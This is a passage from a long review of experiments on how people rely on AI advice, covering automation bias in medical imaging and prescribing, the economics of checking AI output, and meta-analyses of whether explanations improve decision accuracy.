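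People who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less than others. He et al. interpret this as overconfidence causing under-reliance, but under-reliance could also have caused the measured overestimation, because participants guessed their scores after receiving the advice, and ignoring good advice lowers a score. Suppose two people both guess five out of six, but one follows the AI and gets four while the other ignores it and gets two. The second person counts as the greater overestimator, even if both were equally confident at the start.

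A tutorial tested more directly whether overconfidence kept people from using the AI well. Some participants worked through four practice questions and learned which answers were wrong and why. Their estimates of their own scores became much more accurate. However, the improvement in how people who had overestimated themselves used the AI was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves used the AI significantly worse after the tutorial. He and colleagues suspect that learning how well they had done made these participants feel superior to the AI.

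People who rely heavily on AI can also overestimate their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a language model. In one, the model's help raised scores by about 3 points, so people had evidently accepted plenty of good advice, but they still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. How well people know their own accuracy before they get help is probably a more useful measure. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

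People also reject correct advice when they are unsure of themselves. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice was associated with high uncertainty and harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice did.

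*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports an experiment with 50 expert radiologists and 75 novices, who were other physicians and medical trainees. Both groups had trouble relying on the AI appropriately. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. Annotations also reduced under-reliance and helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This suggests that some participants rejected the advice because they couldn't see what the AI had found, and that being more modest would not have helped them.

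### Whether under-reliance is the commoner error

The head CT result partly reflects the AI's accuracy. When an AI is right on 40 scans out of 50, people have four chances to reject correct advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. Someone who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the wrong advice would wrongly reject advice four times and wrongly accept it three times. Under-reliance would be the more common error, even though this person was three times as likely to make a mistake when the AI was wrong.

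Clinicians also often missed correct advice in the largest set of medical results. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments in which more than 300 clinicians read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments, but the clinicians kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. On the aversion ratio from the dominance view, where 1 means that people miss correct advice as often as they use it, the combined score was about 2 by one of the paper's figures and 1.75 by another. The corresponding score for automation bias was only about 0.2, so the clinicians usually resisted wrong advice.

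The aversion ratio varied widely between experiments. It was about 6 for knee MRIs, but for the heart traces and one of the three endoscopy experiments the data could not exclude a ratio of 1. For spinal X-rays it was about 0.3, meaning that clinicians took correct advice far more often than they missed it. That result comes from only seven specialists reading 12 images each. It is also odd that clinicians were most willing to take correct advice in this experiment, because the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

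All six experiments used the sequential design, as did ChatBench and the logic questions, so they may overstate under-reliance for the reason Schemmer and colleagues gave. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment in which people relied on an AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. But the radiologists in the main version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave no first answer, and they too failed to benefit from a better-performing AI.

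Other physicians have readily accepted wrong advice. *Do as AI say* (2021) found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a person. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study of mammography, radiologists were wrong 22% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 72% of the time when it was incorrect. By those rates, over-reliance was a much more serious problem than ignoring correct advice.

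Counting errors gives a different answer. If the mammography rates held for an AI that was right on 80 cases in 100, radiologists would make about 18 errors despite correct suggestions and 14 after incorrect ones. If the AI were right more than about 77% of the time, most errors would go against its advice, even among radiologists this easily led. Some of these would be mistakes that the advice merely failed to prevent. Real systems may also be more accurate than those in experiments, which would make errors despite correct advice a larger share of all errors.

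The count does not show which error is worse, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally harmful. It also does not show that people should follow the AI more often, because that depends on whether the AI is better than the person at the task. The answer in a 2025 prospective study of brain bleeds, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, was very different from that in the head CT experiment. The AI raised a false alarm on 12.65% of patients without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists, who also caught all 45 bleeds that the AI missed. Radiologists who always copied the AI would have made far more errors of both kinds, but the AI did detect all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed.

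## Why people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* includes two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people make a commission error when they act on a wrong output, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system failed to detect it. A loan officer makes a commission error by refusing a good borrower because the system labelled the application "refuse", and an omission error by missing a forged payslip because no warning appeared. The radiologists in the brain-bleed study would have missed 45 bleeds through omission errors if they had looked only at the scans the AI flagged.

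*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that raises an alert when a prescription looks dangerous. Compared with having no software, participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors when the software worked correctly and 86.6% more when it was wrong. Some of the extra errors came from acting on false alerts, but participants also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

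### Cancers the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in breast screening. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose cases that the product had really got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy patients in whom it marked something suspicious.

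On the 14 missed cancers, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points in these images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in detection, so the readers probably also dismissed some things they had looked at.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients the AI had falsely flagged, compared with 21% when they read without AI, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, shows one such case. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, even though the AI had placed three marks. Those marks had scores of 35 or below, which may have reassured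 the readers.

All ten readers assessed the mammograms without AI first, then with it. In the second round they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy patients. The AI may have caused this, but the same would happen if the readers had become less inclined to call patients back for some other reason, and the study can't fully separate the two. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI and that the study tested only one company's product.

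### Belief in the machine, and the answer seen first

People may follow wrong advice because they believe the machine is better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues encouraged this belief. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

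Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

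The doctors who received faulty advice named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Graders who did not know which doctors had received faulty advice also scored that group's reasoning lower, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

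The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors who would have made mistakes without AI anyway, rather than from doctors whom the advice misled. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm from wrong advice without eliminating it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that people with a more favourable general view of AI accepted more of its mistakes and were less accurate overall when checking its work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The finding is based on the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier.

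However, the AI's early record made no clear difference. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start accepted later errors about as often as those who saw three right ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes from other research that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. Three examples may be too few to change people's existing opinions.

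People also *anchor*, or stay too close to the first answer they encounter. The MRI clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' research anchored on their own first judgment, but when the AI's output comes first, people can anchor on that instead. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding that anchoring is stronger when people have little time.

A label can also influence how people interpret later evidence. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective in the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the second, even though patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Anchoring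 on the label is probably only part of the explanation. The AI had also recommended more doses for the supposedly sensitive patients, so doctors may have seen treatment and recovery together more often in that group and inferred that the treatment caused the recovery.

### What a check is worth

Checking an AI's output takes effort, and that effort changes nothing when the output is right. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

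Effort was one obstacle, and limited knowledge was probably another. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Many of the workers who missed the second kind had probably looked and seen nothing wrong.

The value of a check depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose a mistake costs a bank 50, in any unit, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the classifier errs in 1 case in 10:

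value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a mistake = 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4

If the classifier improves until it errs in 1 case in 50, the same check is worth 0.02 × 0.80 × 50, or 0.8. If the check takes effort worth 2, it is worthwhile with the original classifier but not with the improved one. It is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%.

Better systems thus weaken the motive to check. In this example the bank has no reason to object, because each case costs 3 with the weaker classifier (2 for the check and 1 for the errors the check misses) and only 1 with the better classifier and no checks.

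The calculation assumes that people still catch 80% of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the share caught fell to 60%, a check on the better classifier would be worth only 0.6. Other duties also make checking harder. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

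Small differences between people can then have large effects, as Vishnoi (2026) shows in a model of workers who decide whether to use AI and how hard to check it. If the bank's classifier errs in 1 case in 20, a check is worth 2.03 to an officer who catches 81% of errors, slightly more than the effort, and 1.98 to one who catches 79%, slightly less. If both act on these values, the first checks and lets through errors in about 1% of cases, while the second doesn't check and lets through errors in 5%.

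A person can also check for longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI's draft for an error, with the same chance of finding it in each further minute. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes 10, while an error that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds a threshold:

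threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair) = 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Under Lijo's formula, a person should spend about 12 minutes checking an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes checking one that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. The better AI saves time, but the work becomes more accurate only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%.

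Now suppose the worker believes that an AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time. The worker checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of the finished work contains an error. The worker seems to save 12 minutes per task, but the missed errors turn that into an average loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes, so excessive trust wastes more time here. Lijo tested the prediction only on an AI reviewer, which did check less and miss more errors when told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were. This test doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

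### Paying people to oversee a reliable AI

In the bank example, the cost of 50 falls on the bank. An officer who bears only a tenth of it gains 0.4 from checking the weaker classifier, for an effort of 2. The bank therefore has to make checking worth the officer's effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school modelled what that would take, and they call their result the human-AI contracting paradox. As Knowledge at Wharton summarises it, the more reliable the AI, the more an organisation must pay to keep people vigilant.

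An employer can't observe how carefully someone checked, so suppose it pays a bonus for each correct decision instead. With the weaker classifier, a check changes the result only when the classifier errs and the officer notices, which happens in 8% of cases (0.10 × 0.80). The bonus must be at least 25 (2 ÷ 0.08) to make checking worthwhile. With the better classifier, it must be at least 125 (2 ÷ 0.016). The officer would collect this bonus on almost every case, mostly for answers the classifier would have got right anyway.

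In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if an AI's error rate is p, a scheme that pays a fixed amount per correct answer must pay at least in proportion to 1/p, so the payment rises as the AI becomes more accurate. More elaborate schemes may slow the increase, but none that depends only on accuracy can stop it. The proof assumes that pay never falls below zero, which rules out huge fines for rare mistakes. It also assumes that the employer can find out which answers were right, which a bank cannot do for the applicants it refuses. Yin and colleagues avoid the paradox by planting known errors and paying people to catch them.

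Knowledge at Wharton lists three less helpful ways companies may respond: limiting the use of advanced AI, leaving it unsupervised and accepting the occasional failure, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Oversight takes less effort when an AI's weak points are predictable, because people know where to look.

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that bonuses make people more vigilant. Beck and colleagues promised £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no clear effect, though the reward may have been too small and unlikely to test the idea well. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people and AI together performed better when the bonus depended on how much human judgment was likely to add in each case, but participants completed fewer tasks.

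### Shared responsibility

People may also check less because someone else, or the machine itself, seems responsible for the result. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, reviews flight-simulator experiments in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Two-person crews were as prone to this bias as people working alone. Each crew member may have relied on the other to check, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

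Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The experiments above suggest how. Workers in the study by Beck and colleagues did far worse on errors that required knowledge of the rules, and they rejected fewer figures when the interface required a replacement. The results from the simulator crews show that accountability has to rest on a particular person. A single figure for how often people follow wrong advice therefore means little without a description of the job. Explanations are also part of the interface, and they can make a wrong output more convincing.

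### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, an option that most experiments on reliance do not offer. Some could also see a language model's answer, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions.

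| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | None | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | None | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | 10 cents won or lost | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, pre-recorded | None | 32% | 2% |
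| 3 | On request, pre-recorded | 10 cents, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | None | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | 10 cents, with reminders | 39% | 7% |

In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, and people without it got 27.5%. If people with AI had used it only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would still have got 27.5% right. The advice must therefore have displaced about 18 correct answers per 100 questions.

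In the second experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong, so paid participants with AI, whose confidence averaged 73.5, had good reason to answer. But they got only 17% of the questions right and lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for paid participants without AI. Their main mistake was believing the advice. Payment made people more careful, since they asked for the AI's answer less often and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%.

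These results may be compatible with the evidence that people give AI too little weight, because even heavily discounted advice can outweigh a faint memory. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had at best a faint memory of a film, while the radiologists who discounted the AI's predictions had an X-ray in front of them and years of training.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI got wrong, which ruled out the possibility that people were sensibly deferring to a reliable source. This choice also means that the experiments cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether saying "I don't know" less often is usually harmful. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same behaviour would have raised scores. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. Participants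 also had little reason to suspect that the AI was weak on film details. The stronger models that the researchers tried failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

### When following is reasonable

If an AI is more accurate than a person who can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, that person does best by copying it every time. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, copying leaves 5 errors in 100 cases instead of 30, yet it counts as 100% over-reliance under the traditional measure. Over-reliance is a fault only if the person could have recognised the error with reasonable effort.

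In the prescribing experiment, the software reduced errors by 58.8% when it was right and increased them by 86.6% when it was wrong. If prescribers would make errors equally often in both situations without the software, it reduces errors overall as long as it is right more than roughly 60% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the mammograms. Taib and colleagues' AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set because they had deliberately included cases it got wrong. To offset a 32-point fall in detection on those 14, it would have to raise detection of the other 26 by 17 points. If an AI missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of less than 4 points on the rest would be enough. The same kind of product can therefore reduce detection of the cancers it misses and still improve detection overall. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*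 reports that a week after the eye-tracking study, *Radiology* published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards the level of breast specialists.

Checking a highly accurate AI may be worthwhile when a missed error would do great harm. Suppose 1 woman in 100 has cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten. Only about 1 in 1,000 unmarked mammograms then comes from a woman with cancer. By the earlier formula, a check that catches 80% of those cancers is worthwhile if the harm of a missed cancer is more than 1,250 times the effort of the check. Many people would put the harm far higher than that.

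An AI's accuracy can also change. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser on the eye-tracking study. Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice if a software update made it worse. In Lijo's example, a worker would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors before being 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. If an update changed the AI's error rate, the worker would have to start the count again.

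## What explanations of a prediction do to trust and accuracy

A loan officer who sees only "refuse, 0.70" has to work through the application again to check the label. An explanation might shorten that work, or it might make the label so convincing that the officer skips the check. Dozens of experiments have tested both possibilities. On average, explanations have changed the accuracy of people's decisions very little, but they have improved it in some situations and reduced it in others.

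### Evidence, check or sign of competence

An explanation can provide evidence about the case. If an AI marks a faint shadow on a chest X-ray that the doctor overlooked, the doctor learns something about the patient, and would do so even without seeing the AI's diagnosis. An explanation that shows a loan officer similar past borrowers can also provide evidence. But this evidence is usually one-sided. An explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis points to whatever favours pneumonia, even when the patient has something else.

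People can also use an explanation to check the prediction. The students in the husky experiment lost trust in the classifier because they could see that it relied on snow. A feature attribution might show a loan officer that a refusal was based mainly on an income of £3,000, when the payslip shows £30,000. An absurd counterfactual can also expose a fault, for instance if the applicant would have got the loan by having more unpaid debts. In each case the person compares the explanation with something they know from another source.

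Finally, people may take an explanation as a sign of competence and trust the system more, regardless of what the explanation says. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people queuing for a photocopier usually let someone go ahead of them if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019 with software that recommended meals. Some of their 30 participants saw real explanations, some saw none, and some saw "placebic" explanations, which looked like reasons but contained no information. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations, though with about ten people in each group, the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. Most later experiments have no placebic group, so they can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from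 the effect of having any explanation.

People's responses to wrong predictions help distinguish these routes. People who see an explanation as a sign of competence accept more predictions, right or wrong, while those who can use it to check the prediction accept more right ones and fewer wrong ones. One-sided evidence is harder to identify in the data because, like a sign of competence, it can mislead people when the prediction is wrong.

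### Transparent models and persuasive highlights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some workers saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula had either two inputs or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

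People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were. They reported slightly more confidence in the model in the first experiment, but not in the second.

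The formula also made a mistake that anyone could have found by reading it. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments before they encountered the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula gave people what they needed to check the prediction, but they used it only after something drew their attention to the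 unusual apartment.

Earlier experiments had reported benefits from explanations, but in all those that Bansal, Wu and colleagues tabulated in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), the AI alone did better than people working with it. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions.

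On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law questions, they traced nearly all the loss to people following the AI when it was wrong.

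Phrases picked by a human expert worked no better, so the quality of the highlights does not seem to have been the main problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried "adaptive" explanations, which added the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure predictions less often, as intended, but those who doubted the AI's answer to a law question still had to find the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve.

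The book reviews were an exception, as highlights raised accuracy by 5% on those the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had classified those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and became warier of the AI's advice.

### When checking is easier than solving

In most of these tasks an explanation saves little work. To judge an argument for one answer to a reading question, a person still has to read the passage. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that this is why so many experiments had found no benefit. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving a task or checking the AI's answer against the ease of accepting that answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much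 easier than solving.

Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes and a simulated AI that recommended an exit. Solving a large maze is slow, but a marked route is quick to follow, and it is plainly wrong if it runs through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes but made no difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to understand and when the maze was difficult. This is what we would expect from the earlier calculation of a check's value if explanations make checking easier.

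Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with Bansal, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction. In their view, making the model understandable or describing its reasoning faithfully is not enough. They add that for most decisions, no explanation makes the prediction easy to verify.

A loan officer can verify an applicant's income and judge whether the length of the loan should matter, but nobody can verify in advance that the applicant will default. An explanation that attributes the forecast to these factors may look as sensible when the forecast is wrong as when it is right. Mazes are unusual because a person can check a proposed route at a glance.

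Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, nevertheless found a benefit in lending. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications without AI, with AI alone, or with AI and one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy and feature-based explanations did not, although people found the counterfactuals harder to understand. The counterfactuals worked by increasing reliance and reducing mental effort when the AI was right, and either persuasion or understanding could have had those effects. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict Fok and Weld, even though a counterfactual doesn't show whether an applicant will repay.

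### How closely explanations and trust are linked

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. They call this moderate in the abstract and low in the conclusion, and it is weak by the scale they use. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed widely between studies, so 0.20 is a poor guide to any particular system.

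"Explainability" can mean that people received an explanation or that they felt they understood the system. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (June 2026), reports an experiment in which receiving an explanation had a correlation of only 0.10 with trust in the AI's competence, while feeling that the AI was transparent had a correlation of 0.77. Someone who already likes a system may well rate it highly on both transparency and competence, so a study that relies on such ratings can greatly overstate the effect of explanations.

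In one study, 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP values for the AI's answer. The researchers had tampered with some of the input data so that the AI, normally 98% accurate, was wrong half the time. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice slightly lowered their accuracy.

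Matschak and colleagues then looked at how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes went with more harmful switches. Among people with the same levels of trust and perceived responsibility, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer. In standardised units, the effects add up as follows:

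total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility = −0.26 + 0.21 + 0.22 = +0.17

This fits the idea that an explanation can help people check a prediction while also making them less inclined to check it. But the researchers randomized who got explanations, not who felt the AI was transparent, so they can't rule out that more trusting people both gave higher transparency ratings and followed more advice. Getting an explanation correlated at 0.11 with harmful switches and at 0.04 with helpful ones, and both could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment is better evidence about people who feel they understand an AI than about the effect of giving people an explanation.

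### A gain of 0.09 standard deviations

Experiments that compare explained with unexplained predictions give the most direct evidence on accuracy. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) could use only nine articles, and their comparison of explained with unexplained AI covered 999 observations. The average gain from explanations was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They estimated that the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so an explanation might do considerable harm or considerable good, depending on the setting.

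Haag repeated the exercise in 2026 with 27 articles. The main comparison included 7,706 people. The table gives his estimates, and the last column converts them to percentage points, assuming that people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Comparison | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
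| Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.1 |
| The same, example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.7 |
| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

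The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If it is 10 points and people given advice without explanations get 75 out of 100 decisions right on average, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would raise that to about 76. The average person with explanations would then score higher than 54% of the people without them, instead of 50%. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, where scores with AI advice had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same gain would be less than half a point.

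One more correct decision in a hundred could be worthwhile in a hospital that makes thousands, provided the explanations take little time. But the estimate may be too high, because studies with weaker methods reported larger gains, and in those at low risk of bias the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the 0.52 comes from the AI's predictions, which people could have had without explanations.

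Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation and concluded that type alone doesn't account for the varied results. Some types may still work better than others, because the confidence intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both a useful gain and an equally large loss. Cau and Spano's good result with counterfactuals therefore doesn't contradict the pooled figure.

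The small average effect also helps explain why experiments have seemed to disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.09, a researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group. Bansal and colleagues had about 100. With groups of that size, most results would fall between −0.19 and 0.37 by chance alone, even if explanations had the same effect everywhere. Some experiments would therefore appear to show that explanations harm decisions, and others that they help a lot.

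Haag's figures cover only the accuracy of yes/no decisions, not time saved or what people learn for later cases. They also average over right and wrong predictions, so they can't show whether an explanation helped people catch the wrong ones or only made people agree more often.

### Boxes and heatmaps on medical images

A chest X-ray experiment examined right and wrong AI advice separately. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight patients with advice from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the AI's advice, which came with one of two explanations. A "local" explanation drew a box around the suspicious area, while a "global" explanation showed X-rays from earlier patients with the diagnosis that the AI proposed.

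| Explanation | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box on the X-ray) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar past X-rays) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes gave a clear advantage when the AI's advice was correct and a small disadvantage, possibly due to chance, when it was incorrect. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right, and the researchers warn that this could become over-reliance.

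These figures still favour the boxes, although the concern is reasonable. When three-quarters of the advice is right, accuracy averages about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with past X-rays. Even if the loss on wrong advice is real, boxes would give higher overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. A more troubling result is that physicians missed the correct diagnosis in about three out of four cases when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. A box helps a doctor find a shadow, but it doesn't show that the shadow is harmless or that the real problem is elsewhere. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than advice without one.

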